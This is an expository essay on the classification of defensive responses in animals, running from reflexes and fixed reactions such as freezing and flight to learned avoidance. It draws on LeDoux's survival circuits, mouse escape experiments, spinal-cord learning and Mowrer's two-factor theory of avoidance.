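# Reflexes, defensive reactions and learned avoidance, and which of them make a survival circuit

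## Kinds of response to danger and what a survival circuit is

Defensive behaviour is anything an animal does to protect itself from harm. It includes flinches, the postures and escape runs that all members of a species share, and tricks that an individual has learned from its own bad experiences. In 2012 the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed the term "survival circuit" for a brain mechanism that detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and organises responses to it. Whether a response is evidence of such a circuit depends partly on what kind of response it is.

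A rat in a box can show most of these responses to danger. The box has two compartments joined by a doorway, and its floor of metal bars can deliver a mild electric shock. A sudden loud noise makes the rat startle, tightening the muscles of its neck and back almost at once. Later the experimenter plays a tone and follows it with a shock. After a few repetitions, the rat freezes when the tone starts, crouching and moving only to breathe. The experimenter then lets the rat stop the tone and prevent the shock by crossing to the other compartment while the tone is on. Over many trials the rat freezes less and crosses more, until it avoids most of the shocks.

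### Built-in responses and learned ones

Startle is a reflex, a fast, built-in response of one or a few muscles that is usually stronger when the stimulus is stronger. Blinking at a puff of air is another reflex. Freezing is a fixed reaction. Fixed reactions are also built in, but they are coordinated patterns, often involving the whole body, that a threat sets off. Campese, Sears and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Foundations of Reaction and Action in Aversive Motivation*, point out that freezing takes effort because the animal has to keep muscles contracted throughout its body to hold the posture. Changes in its internal organs supply the energy.

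Flight is also a fixed reaction, and whether an animal freezes or flees depends a good deal on how close the danger is. According to *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, humans and rodents typically freeze first when a threat has actually appeared, then flee when it is about to strike.

"Built in" means the animal needs no personal experience of the danger. Campese and colleagues cite an experiment on two strains of deer mice that had spent two generations away from their natural environments. The mice still responded in ways specific to the predator their ancestors had lived with, and they tended to fare better against that predator than against an unfamiliar one.

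The rat in the box learned that the tone predicts the shock, but it did not learn how to freeze. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another, whatever the animal does. In the first stage of the experiment, the shock came regardless of how the rat behaved. A single pairing of tone and shock can be enough to make a rat freeze at the next tone, and the learning can last for years. To check that the pairing is responsible, experimenters give other rats the same tones and shocks at separate times, and those rats hardly freeze at the tone.

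"Pavlovian" refers to a kind of learning, not a kind of response, and this learning can affect reflexes as well as fixed reactions. For instance, a rat startles harder at a noise while a light is on if that light has regularly preceded a shock. The startle is still innate, but learning has changed which circumstances affect it.

Rats have no inborn tendency to cross the box when they hear the tone, and experimenters can train them to press a lever or turn a wheel instead. The rat learns to cross because crossing prevents the shock. Learning a response because of its consequences is called instrumental learning, and performing a learned response that prevents harm is called active avoidance. The tone in such a task is called the warning signal. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, a review of these experiments, describes a shift during training: Pavlovian learning dominates early, when the animals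 mostly freeze, and instrumental learning becomes dominant as they find that crossing prevents the shock. The two kinds of learning interfere with each other, since a rat cannot cross while it is freezing.

Goal-directed action is one of two products of instrumental learning. It depends on knowing what the action brings about and still valuing that outcome. Its physical form can vary with the situation. Campese and colleagues illustrate this with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, where people near the explosions first froze and then fled. Had the explosion been on a boat, survivors in the water would have pursued the same goal by swimming. Someone with friends in the crowd might have looked for them before leaving.

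A habit also begins as a response that led to a good outcome, but a stimulus comes to trigger it regardless of that outcome's current value. Habits usually form after much repetition. Switching off the light when leaving a room is a harmless habit, and a useful one because it frees attention for other things. Compulsive handwashing is a harmful one, in which a sensible precaution against infection is repeated whether or not it brings any benefit.

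Psychologists call a response *elicited* if a stimulus triggers it, and *emitted* if the organism produces it to achieve an outcome and the stimulus is only part of what prompts it. Reflexes, fixed reactions and habits are all elicited, and only goal-directed actions are emitted.

### Six categories

In 2018 LeDoux and the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw put these distinctions into a single scheme, with goal-directed action split three ways.

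| Category | Elicited or emitted | Instrumental | Goal-directed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Elicited | No | No | Startle |
| Fixed reaction patterns | Elicited | No | No | Freezing |
| Habits | Elicited | Yes | No | Avoidance that persists without evidence that harm would come otherwise |
| Action–outcome behaviours | Emitted | Yes | Yes | Avoidance learned from a history of harm |
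| Deliberative actions, implicit | Emitted | Yes | Yes | Avoidance of a possible harm that the animal anticipates nonconsciously |
| Deliberative actions, explicit | Emitted | Yes | Yes | A plan to escape or avoid harm, with conscious fear as its motive |

The three middle columns do not distinguish all six rows. Reflexes and fixed reactions have identical entries, and the last three categories also match one another. Reflexes differ from fixed reactions in features such as speed, the number of muscles involved and whether a stronger stimulus produces a stronger response. The last three categories differ in how the animal comes to expect the outcome.

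In an action–outcome behaviour, the animal expects an outcome from direct experience, as when a rat has crossed before and received no shock. In a deliberative action, the animal has to work out the outcome from other things it knows. LeDoux and Daw imagine someone who has escaped danger in the past by running and is now trapped on a riverbank. This person has never escaped by swimming, but can infer from what running achieved that swimming could do the same. Such deliberation can be implicit (nonconscious), and they think it mostly is in other animals. Their example of explicit deliberation is a person on a dark street who sees alarming figures ahead, feels afraid and decides on a different route. They concede that even here the decision may come first and the conscious reason afterwards, which makes the last two rows hard to tell apart in practice.

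Daw's field calls all three kinds of goal-directed action "model-based" because they use some representation of what leads to what. For the rat, this can be as simple as "crossing, then no shock". Habits are "model-free" because choosing the response no longer involves predicting its result. The tendency to respond remains from past success.

The evidence for the rows of the table is uneven. Researchers have studied startle and freezing in rodents in great detail. In 2018, LeDoux and Daw had only indirect evidence for avoidance habits, and they relied on experiments in which animals work for food. They knew of very little work on deliberative avoidance. The scheme is therefore partly a summary of findings and partly a proposal about what experimenters should find, and the lower half of the table is mostly proposal.

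The meaning of "reaction" varies between schemes. Campese and colleagues, including LeDoux, had earlier sorted behaviour into reflexes, reactions, actions and habits, which made habits separate from reactions. In the 2018 scheme, "reaction" covers every elicited response, including habits, even though the table groups habits with the instrumental behaviours. Here, "fixed reaction" always means a built-in pattern such as freezing or flight, habits are called habits rather than reactions, and "action" on its own means a goal-directed action.

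### Why "survival circuit" and not "fear circuit"

The categories describe responses. The survival circuit belongs among their causes. LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, calls survival circuits "sensory-motor integrative devices that serve specific adaptive purposes". Such a circuit picks up information about one kind of challenge or opportunity and uses it to control behaviour, along with adjustments inside the body, in ways that help to resolve the situation. (How much this definition demands is a question that needs the finer distinctions between responses first.)

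LeDoux's minimum list of survival circuits includes circuits for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He identifies a circuit by its function, not by the movements it produces. For example, he takes the core of the defence circuit to be much the same in all mammals, even though most flee on four legs, bats fly and whales swim.

The defensive survival circuit was commonly called the "fear circuit" or "fear system". LeDoux used these names for years, but in *Coming to terms with fear* (2014) he calls this a mistake. Most people assume that a fear system exists to produce the feeling of being afraid, but the experiments had measured freezing, and changes in things like heart rate, after a tone that had previously preceded a shock. In LeDoux's view, activity in a defensive survival circuit can contribute to the feeling of fear in creatures able to be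 aware of that activity, but other processes in the brain produce the feeling itself.

His main evidence comes from people, who can say what they feel. When experimenters show people a threatening picture too briefly for them to notice it, their bodies can still respond, but they report no particular feeling even when asked to look for one. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex respond to visual threats in the same way. Patients with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is central to threat learning, do not acquire the conditioned bodily response but consciously remember the conditioning session. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which supports conscious memory of events, acquire the response but do not remember the session.

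LeDoux also discusses a woman who could still feel fear after losing the amygdala on both sides of her brain. The finding surprised the researchers and made headlines in leading journals. He thinks it should not have surprised anyone, because the only reason to expect otherwise was the belief that the amygdala produces feelings of fear.

This evidence indicates that the defensive response can occur without a feeling that the person can report. It leaves open whether the rat in the box feels anything, a question LeDoux thinks science cannot settle. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp disagreed, arguing that similar behaviour in people and other animals strongly suggests similar experience. We can sort the responses without resolving this disagreement, because only the last row of the table necessarily involves conscious fear.

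LeDoux's second reason for the new term was that words for feelings may group together behaviours that depend on separate brain circuits. His scheme has no anger circuit, for example, because different kinds of aggression use different circuits. An animal uses defence circuitry when it attacks to protect itself, reproductive circuitry when it fights a rival for a mate, and feeding circuitry when it kills prey. A researcher who starts from the human word "anger" and looks for its circuit in a cat is likely to mix up the three.

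He also proposed renaming the laboratory procedure from "fear conditioning" to "threat conditioning", arguing that the tone becomes a threat whether or not the animal becomes afraid. Researchers still use both the old and new terms. *The risks of unconcern*, a paper on people and animals with unusually low sensitivity to threat, notes that researchers who study the underlying biology tend to avoid words like "fear" and "anxiety" for their rodents and use names such as "defensive survival circuit" instead.

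### One movement, several possible causes

When the trained rat crosses promptly each time the tone sounds, the crossing could be flight, a fixed reaction that the tone has come to trigger through Pavlovian conditioning. It could also be a habit, or the rat could be crossing to prevent a shock that it still has reason to avoid. The way the rat moves can help an observer identify flight, since innate flight is a stereotyped burst of activity and LeDoux and Daw think that trained avoidance usually looks quite different. But an observer can't tell by watching whether the rat is crossing out of habit or to prevent the shock, because both are the same learned movement under different control.

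Stillness can also be ambiguous. A rat may be motionless because it is freezing or because it has learned that staying put prevents the shock. Psychologists call the learned response passive avoidance. This ambiguity is one reason so much of the research uses tasks in which the animal must move. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* explains that active avoidance has a clearer instrumental component and is easier to distinguish from freezing.

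So the judgement has to rest on what happens when someone intervenes. The first question about any protective response is whether it is built in and, if so, whether it is a reflex or a fixed reaction. If it seems to be learned, an experimenter can change its consequences and see whether the response changes too. If it does, outcome devaluation can separate goal-directed actions from habits. The experimenter makes the outcome less valuable and checks, without giving further feedback, whether the response declines. Damaging or silencing particular parts of the brain provides separate evidence, because freezing and avoidance rely on partly different circuits. Tests of single responses can still miss what the psychologist Nico Frijda called action readiness, a state of preparedness that an animal may act on in many different ways. We can then ask which of these a survival circuit requires, and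 ask the same question about a robot's collision reflex, a program that has learned from rewards and penalties, or a language model that steers away from some outcome.

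## Telling a reflex from a fixed defensive reaction

LeDoux and Daw's table does not separate reflexes from fixed reactions, but an observer can check five other features: how soon the response begins, how many muscles it uses, whether a stronger stimulus makes it stronger, how coordinated the movements are, and how the response changes with context. These features typically differ between the two but do not define them, and some are much more useful than others.

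### Startle and freezing compared

Latency, the delay between stimulus and response, is the best first test. A rodent startles within 6 to 10 milliseconds of a loud noise. The signal travels from the ear through two groups of brainstem cells, first the cochlear nucleus and then the pontine reticular nucleus, which connects to the motor neurons that control muscles in the face, neck, back and legs. This path is so short that the rest of the brain has almost no time to identify what made the noise. Freezing begins more slowly and depends on a longer route through the amygdala. Flight is also slower than startle. A mouse takes about 200 milliseconds to begin escaping from a shape that looms overhead.

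The number of muscles involved is a weaker guide to whether a response is a reflex or a fixed reaction. A blink uses very few muscles, but startle, also a reflex, uses muscles up and down the body. It stiffens a mammal's neck and back, which the animal cannot see, making them harder for an attacker to pierce. Some fixed reactions, such as facial expressions and cries, use fewer muscles than startle.

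Stimulus intensity is a better guide to telling the two apart. A louder noise produces a bigger startle, up to a limit, and a touch at the same moment makes the startle bigger still. Freezing follows the strength of the threat less closely, and a change in strength may produce a different behaviour. In *PAG-dependent defensive strategy selection*, a 2026 study, mice shifted between freezing and more active defence depending on which of two tone intensities they heard.

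Anyone making this check should vary the strength of the stimulus but keep its duration the same. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) projected an expanding dark spot above mice that had nowhere to hide. The mice froze for about 0.6 seconds on average under the ordinary spot and for 7.9 seconds under one that expanded slowly. They may have stayed still only for as long as the spot kept growing, so the longer freezing is not clear evidence of a graded response.

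Startle clearly involves less coordination than freezing or flight. It is one quick burst of muscle contraction, whereas a freezing rat has to stop what it was doing, take up a posture and hold it. A fleeing mouse turns its head towards its destination before it starts to run.

Context affects reflexes and fixed defensive reactions in different ways. It can make a startle reflex larger or smaller. It can also replace freezing with flight, and this switch suggests that the animal has several fixed reactions available and that something selects among them.

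### Why learning does not separate them

Learning can alter reflexes as well as fixed reactions. For example, a rat that has learned that a light predicts shock startles more strongly when the light is on. Signals from the amygdala strengthen the startle by acting on cells in the pontine reticular nucleus that are already part of the reflex's pathway.

The light only enlarges a startle that the noise sets off, whereas a tone that has preceded a shock can trigger freezing by itself. But a reflex can also acquire a learned trigger. If a tone regularly precedes a puff of air to the eye, the tone alone will come to trigger a blink. Blinking is still a reflex and freezing a fixed reaction, even though each now has a learned trigger.

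### How the distance of a threat selects the response

In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defensive behaviour depends on threat imminence, meaning how close the animal is to being caught. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015) describe four stages of imminence in *The ecology of human fear*. At first the animal is somewhere safe, such as its nest. When it leaves to look for food, it becomes more vigilant, although it has not detected a predator. Once it notices a predator that has not yet attacked, it typically freezes. If the predator chases it, the animal flees, and at very close range it may fight.

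Each response suits its stage. Turning towards a possible threat helps the animal identify it. Freezing makes the animal harder to see and gives it time to gather more information. Flight increases its distance from a predator that has already found it. Fighting is a last resort when escape has failed or is impossible.

An animal's response depends on whether it can escape as well as on its distance from the threat. Mobbs and colleagues describe experiments in which a rat placed far from a cat froze, or fled if it had an escape route. When it was closer to the cat, it fled or fought. The time left before a threat arrives can have a similar effect to distance. In *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, mice heard two sounds in succession before a shock. They froze mostly during the first three seconds of the first sound, and flight then became more common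 as the shock approached.

Another test is to increase threat imminence by bringing the same threat closer. If the animal does more of the same thing, the response may be a reflex. If it stops freezing and runs, it has switched from one fixed reaction to another. However, a nearer predator also looks bigger and sounds louder, so distance and intensity are hard to vary separately.

The stages also make a neat division look less likely. In *Space, Time, and Fear*, Mobbs, Headley and colleagues (2020) associate sudden or close threats with a small set of reflexive responses and distant threats with planning, but they add that the two forms of control are often intertwined.

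### Barrett and Finlay's case against reflexes

Barrett and Finlay (2018) argue in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* that even reflexes are purposeful actions, which an animal adjusts to its circumstances. They also argue that the word "reflex" is not very useful when researchers study behaviour in its natural setting.

Their main example is the zebrafish larva, which is about five millimetres long and has almost no experience of the world. When something looms towards it, the larva can flip its body away in under 24 milliseconds. Mauthner neurons in its brainstem drive this movement, known as a C-bend. If the larva has another 50 milliseconds, it relies less on those neurons and escapes in a less predictable direction. With up to 200 milliseconds, it can take account of places to hide, using circuits throughout its brain. Varying the escape is useful because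 predators learn to anticipate one that is always the same.

A defender of the taxonomy can reply that these are several responses to one threat, and that the fastest of them is a reflex by the usual criteria. Barrett and Finlay themselves cite research on tentacled snakes, which can exploit the fish's rapid escape only because it is predictable. Still, the Mauthner neurons gradually lose control of the response as the fish gets more time to react, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between the fast escape and the slower ones.

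Barrett and Finlay also object to the way laboratories test animals. A rodent alone in a bare box has nowhere to hide and no companions to warn it, and the noises or shocks it faces do not respond to its behaviour as a real predator would. Barrett and Finlay therefore expect its defensive behaviour to look more immediate and stereotyped there than in the wild.

In several experiments, mice changed their defensive response to looming shapes with experience. In *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, mice mostly froze, but escape became their most common response after three days of getting used to the arena and its shelter. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* reports that repeated exposure can almost abolish escape. The experimenters first showed 59 mice a series of 24 looming shapes with gradually increasing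 contrast. On later tests, the mice failed to escape in 171 of 177 trials. In *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, animals that met a looming disc on the way to a reward then made more trips into the arena, but shorter ones.

However, these results concern freezing and flight, and the taxonomy already allows context to select between those. There is less evidence about reflexes. Barrett and Finlay concede that an animal's intentions may not entirely govern startle, but insist that they have some influence on it. *Top down control of spinal sensorimotor circuits essential for survival* provides some support for this view, describing how the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, controls which sensory signals pass through the spinal cord during defensive behaviour. An animal's defensive state can therefore affect how its spinal reflexes work.

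But a response that takes 10 milliseconds leaves little time to assess the situation after the noise starts. Context presumably acts beforehand, by making the pathway more or less responsive, and a response modified in this way can still be called a reflex.

Barrett and Finlay's last argument is that the nervous system has to assemble each run afresh and cannot play back a stored program, because running uphill takes different muscle contractions from running on the flat. This is a good reason not to take "fixed" too literally, but it does not rule out a built-in tendency to run, because a pattern can stay constant while its muscle contractions vary. Overall, their criticism counts more against the word "fixed" than against the word "reflex".

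### Escape to a remembered shelter

Mouse escape is a harder case for the taxonomy, because here learning determines where the animal goes and sometimes whether it runs at all.

Vale and colleagues put mice in a circular arena with 20 identical holes, only one of which led to a shelter. All the mice found the shelter within the seven minutes they had to explore. The researchers then projected the expanding dark spot from above, either directly over the mouse or between the mouse and the shelter. In both cases the mice turned their heads towards the shelter and then ran to it, even when this meant running towards the threat. A mouse that simply moved away from danger would not take these routes.

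A threatening ultrasonic sound also made the mice run every time they were out in the arena, but only 6% of the time when they were already inside a shelter, where it was almost as loud. They could learn the shelter's location from a single visit as short as 18 seconds. When the researchers removed a shelter from the centre of the arena, mice ran to the empty spot and stayed there for a few seconds, although mice normally avoid open spaces. They were heading for a remembered place and did not need to see or feel a shelter when they arrived.

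In another experiment, the researchers moved the shelter to the opposite side of the arena and waited for each of nine mice to visit it. At the next threat, four ran to the new location. Five ran to the old one, but four of those then ran straight on to the new one. After four trials on average, all nine were escaping repeatedly to the new location.

When Vale and colleagues closed the shelter completely, the same overhead spot made mice freeze in 71% of trials and flee in only 11%. The mice resumed fleeing after the shelter reopened. The researchers suggest that escape may depend on a model of the surroundings and on the expected outcome, which would make it similar to goal-directed action.

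A defender can answer that the threat sets off flight and memory determines its direction. *From goals to actions*, a conference talk, reports evidence for this division. The researchers silenced a pathway between the retrosplenial cortex and the superior colliculus, two brain areas that represent the direction of the shelter. The mice still escaped but went the wrong way, even though their general ability to navigate was intact.

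The choice of escape route also has a built-in component. Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, found that mice favour short paths that point towards the shelter. The mice did this at their first threat, after about ten minutes of exploration, so they needed to learn the layout but did not need practice at escaping.

Experiments with obstacles give the defender better evidence, because they show how inflexible escape can be. *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) describes work by Philip Shamash and colleagues in which a wall stood between mice and their shelter. At first, when the mice heard a frightening sound, they ran straight towards the shelter and found their way around the wall when they reached it. After 20 minutes in the arena, they ran to the end of the wall first and then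 to the shelter. They often kept doing this after the researchers removed the wall and opened a shorter route.

*Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (Shamash, Lee and colleagues, 2023) investigated how mice learn this detour. All the mice explored for 20 minutes with the wall in place. In one group, whenever a mouse ran towards the wall's left end, the researchers used light to stimulate part of the brain that controls movement, which made the mouse stop and turn. These mice still explored the area as much as the others. The researchers then removed the wall and played a threatening sound.

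Mice that had practised the run headed for where the end of the wall had been in 42% of their escapes on that side. Mice whose practice runs the researchers had blocked did so in 13%, not significantly more than mice that had never met a wall. Mice allowed two practice runs before the blocking began headed there in 65% of escapes, so the stimulation had not just taught the mice to avoid the place. To learn to escape that way, the mice had to run towards the end of the wall, because seeing the wall and walking around it was not enough.

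This doesn't look like the behaviour of an animal that works out the best route from an up-to-date map. However, mice were just as inflexible when looking for food, so the inflexibility isn't specific to defence. It also doesn't explain why mice in Vale and colleagues' experiment began to freeze when the shelter was closed, without first making a failed escape. The most reasonable reading is that flight is a fixed reaction with a learned destination, and that knowledge of the surroundings helps to determine whether it occurs. Separate tests are needed to show whether flight is also goal-directed.

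### Learning in nerve cords without a brain

Isolated nerve cords can learn from the consequences of their responses, so the spinal cord does more than produce built-in responses.

The earliest of these experiments used insects, which have a nerve cord along the belly instead of a spinal cord. In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*, Horridge suspended headless cockroaches and locusts and shocked them repeatedly depending on the position of a leg. The insects learned to hold the leg in a position that avoided the shock. In *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, Horridge (1962) suggested that the nerve clusters nearest the leg might have to store such lasting changes, because detailed information about the leg's position may never reach the brain.

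Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, found something similar in rats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that the hind legs had no connection to the brain. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the apparatus. The rat's hind legs hang freely, with a wire on one paw. When the leg extends, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit that shocks a muscle and makes the leg bend. Over time, the rats kept the leg bent for longer.

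Each of these rats had a partner that received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of its own leg position. The shocks made the partner's leg bend too, but the partner did not learn to keep it bent. According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, the start of the shock drove the learning, not its end. When the researchers later tested both groups under the same conditions, the trained rats still held the leg up for longer. The partners were worse off than rats that had received no shocks. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that the partners fail to learn even when they can control the shock, and that this deficit lasts for more than a day.

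In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, a study in mice, Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024) identified some of the cells involved. According to RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, the mice learned to keep a leg raised within ten minutes of training. Their partners, which had no control over the shocks, did not learn. When the researchers swapped the roles the next day, the trained mice still kept their legs up.

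Learning the position required a group of neurons towards the back of the spinal cord, while recalling it required another group towards the front. Silencing the front group the day after training made the spinal cord behave as if it had learned nothing, and stimulating those neurons made recall 80% faster.

A defender of the taxonomy can point out that the reflex is still there, since a shock makes the leg bend even in the partners. Training changes how long the leg stays up between shocks. The taxonomy also classifies responses, not parts of the nervous system, so it is compatible with some instrumental learning in the spinal cord. And learning from consequences does not imply a goal, since habits form the same way.

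Even so, the raised leg does not fit neatly into any row of the table. Its consequences maintain it, as they would a habit. But LeDoux and Daw describe instrumental responses as arbitrary, like pressing a lever, and the shock makes a rat bend its leg anyway. The experiments therefore undermine any rule that a movement must be a reflex if it is simple or if the spinal cord can produce it alone.

### How a wrong label shows up

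Changing the surroundings while keeping the stimulus the same usually exposes a wrong label. For example, when a spot makes a mouse flee, moving the shelter changes the direction of the run, and closing the shelter makes most mice freeze instead. A researcher who had labelled flight a hard-wired reflex because it is fast, innate and reliable would have expected the same spot to keep producing the same run. That label leaves out the shelter's effect on the response.

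The opposite mistake is to assume that an animal running to shelter has worked out the best route. When the wall is removed, many mice still take the detour around where it stood. For the raised leg, the useful test is to give shocks regardless of the leg's position. A reflex would not depend on a link between position and shock, but untrained animals do not learn to keep the leg raised without that link.

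One trial may not be enough to tell whether flight is hard-wired. Five of Vale and colleagues' nine mice ran to the old shelter the first time, and a researcher who stopped after that trial could easily have mistaken their flight for a hard-wired reaction.

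## Two-factor theory and the test for learning from consequences

If a protective response is neither a reflex nor a fixed reaction, the animal probably learned it. To find out whether the animal learned it because of its consequences, experimenters usually make the same comparison as in the spinal cord experiments. One rat can cancel the shock by crossing the box while the tone is on, and its "yoked" partner receives the same tones and shocks whatever it does. If only the first rat comes to cross reliably when the tone starts, it probably does so because crossing prevents the shock.

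Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in mice in *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*. Eight mice could end a warning signal and prevent a shock by crossing a low hurdle, and by the fifth day of training they avoided the shock reliably. Seven yoked mice did not learn to cross when the signal came on, so pairing the signal with the shock was not enough to produce the crossing.

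In a related check, the omission test, the animal loses something it wants when it responds. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe how this test changed the interpretation of pecking in pigeons. In the original experiment, a disc lit up and grain followed, whether or not the pigeon pecked the disc. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked it at some point in 160 trials, and it looked as though they were pecking to get the grain. Other researchers then withheld the grain whenever a pigeon pecked. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began pecking anyway. Others, which had earlier earned grain by pecking, kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials after the rule changed to withhold grain when they pecked.

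*Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) describes a painful equivalent. Squirrel monkeys on a leash tended to pull at it when shocked. When the experimenters made pulling bring the next shock sooner, the monkeys still could not stop.

Cases like these are a reason to test an arbitrary response, such as turning a wheel. Pigeons naturally peck at food and frightened rats naturally run, so a signal may come to trigger either movement through Pavlovian conditioning alone, which is much less likely with wheel-turning. But the fact that running is typical of the species doesn't rule out that a rat learned to run because running prevents a shock.

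An arbitrary response also helps with a weakness in the yoked comparison. An animal's defence depends partly on whether it can escape, so the rat with control might flee while its partner freezes or gives up, even if neither has learned a new response. Uncontrollable shock can also impair later learning, as it did in Grau and colleagues' rats. Lloyd and Dayan describe dogs that, after inescapable shocks, were poor at avoiding or escaping shocks in a second apparatus where both were possible. Adding a third group that receives no shocks lets the experimenter see how much of the difference comes from harm to the yoked animals.

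### Bekhterev's dogs

Early researchers took avoidance for a Pavlovian reflex. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, trace this view to the Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev, who gave dogs a signal followed by a shock. The dogs came to lift a leg at the signal, before the shock arrived. This looked like Ivan Pavlov's result, in which dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome that had preceded food. In both cases, the signal apparently came to trigger the dogs' response to the biologically important event that followed it.

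Pavlov's dogs received food whether or not they salivated, whereas Bekhterev's dogs could cancel the shock by lifting the leg. Bekhterev's procedure was therefore instrumental as well as Pavlovian, and nobody could tell from the dogs' behaviour whether they lifted the leg because a signal had been paired with the shock or because lifting it prevented the shock.

In 1938 Brogden, Lipman and Culler separated the effect of pairing a tone with shock from the effect of avoiding the shock. They put guinea pigs in a wheel and sounded a tone before each shock. Running during the tone cancelled the shock for one group but not for the other. The guinea pigs that could cancel the shock came to run on practically every trial, while the others ran much less often. A purely Pavlovian account predicts the opposite, if anything, because the second group received more pairings of tone and shock.

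Bekhterev's interpretation is still partly right. In an experiment by Krypotos and colleagues, people saw pictures of two shapes, one of which always preceded a shock. The researchers then detached the electrodes and asked the participants to make symbolic movements towards or away from the shapes. Participants were quicker to avoid the shape that had preceded the shock and approach the other one than to do the reverse. Avoiding a shape had never prevented a shock, so Pavlovian learning can produce a readiness to avoid. But the guinea pig results show that it doesn't produce reliable avoidance by itself.

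### How the absence of a shock can reinforce a response

If consequences maintain avoidance, it is hard to say what the consequence is. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike had studied cats escaping from boxes by clawing at a loop or a latch. This work led to his law of effect, quoted by Staddon in *Reward and Punishment*, which holds that responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation. Escape from a box or from a shock that has already begun fits the law easily. But when a rat crosses in time, no shock follows, and the same is true of almost everything else a rat does. The behaviourists who dominated psychology at the time were unwilling to explain the crossing by an event that had not happened.

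In the 1940s, the American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer offered a solution now called two-factor theory. First, the rat learns to fear the warning signal through Pavlovian conditioning, because the signal regularly precedes the shock. Then, when the rat happens to cross, the signal ends and the rat's fear falls. Through instrumental learning, this fall in fear reinforces crossing, meaning that it makes crossing more likely next time. According to Mowrer, the rat crosses to escape the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

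Neal Miller agreed with Mowrer that a reduction in fear reinforces the response, but he thought such reductions provided all the reinforcement in these experiments, including in the first step, learning to fear the signal. Mowrer's view that this step needs only the pairing of signal and shock fitted the evidence better.

Miller also supplied some of the best early evidence for the second step. In an experiment published in 1948, he shocked rats in a white compartment and let them run into a black one. He then stopped the shocks, closed the door between the two and put the rats back in the white compartment. Many learned to turn a small wheel that opened the door. When he disconnected the wheel and made a lever open the door, they learned to press the lever. There was no longer a shock to escape or prevent, so the likely reinforcer was getting away from a place they feared.

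*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a more recent experiment with the same logic. Rodents received an unavoidable shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same time, let the animals jump a barrier. Over the next 20 trials, the animals jumped sooner and sooner. They were learning to avoid a shock that no longer came, which makes sense if getting away from the light was itself a relief.

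Leon Kamin's 1956 experiment is less favourable to Mowrer. Crossing normally ends the warning signal and prevents the shock, and Kamin separated these two effects. For one group of rats crossing did both, for a second it only ended the signal, for a third it only prevented the shock, and for a fourth it did neither. The first group avoided most often, the fourth least often, and the other two fell in between. Ending the signal mattered, as the theory requires. But preventing the shock also mattered, even when the signal stayed on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the missing shock is only a by-product.

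### Avoidance after the shocks stop

Two-factor theory implies that avoidance should eventually cause its own decline. Each time a rat avoids the shock, it experiences the signal without the shock. Repeating this experience, which psychologists call extinction, normally reduces fear. With less fear to relieve, the rat should avoid less.

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne tested this in 1953. They trained dogs to jump a barrier when a signal came on, using very strong shocks, and then switched the shocks off. The dogs were still jumping after 200 trials without a shock.

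Solomon and Wynne proposed an explanation of why the fear lasts that preserves the theory. A well-trained dog jumps within a few seconds, so it experiences only the beginning of the signal and has little chance to learn that the rest is harmless. If its fear does weaken, the dog hesitates, hears more of the signal, becomes frightened again and is again relieved when it jumps.

If this explanation is right, avoidance should weaken when the experimenter makes the animal stay, and it generally does. Macdonald and colleagues blocked the hurdle with a transparent barrier for one session and presented the warning signal without shocks. When they removed the barrier, still without shocks, the mice avoided about half as often as before. But the result fits a rival theory equally well. Martin Seligman and James Johnston suggested in 1973 that the animal holds two expectations, that a shock will come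 if it stays and that no shock will come if it jumps. An animal that always jumps confirms the second expectation but never tests the first. Blocking the jump makes the animal stay, and it learns that the shock it expected doesn't come.

Avoidance doesn't last forever. The rodents that learned to jump after the shocks had ended kept jumping for many trials, but by trial 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. Solomon's dogs went 200 trials without any decline, but his shocks were unusually severe, so it would be a mistake to treat their persistence as typical.

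A second experiment is evidence against the claim that fear drives the response. In 1963 Kamin, Brimer and Black trained rats in a two-compartment box until they had avoided 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. They measured fear separately, by playing the warning signal while the rats pressed a lever for food in a different box. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing indicates how afraid it is. The signal suppressed pressing less in the rats that had avoided 27 times in a row than in those that had avoided 9 times, so the more practised rats were less afraid even though they were avoiding very well.

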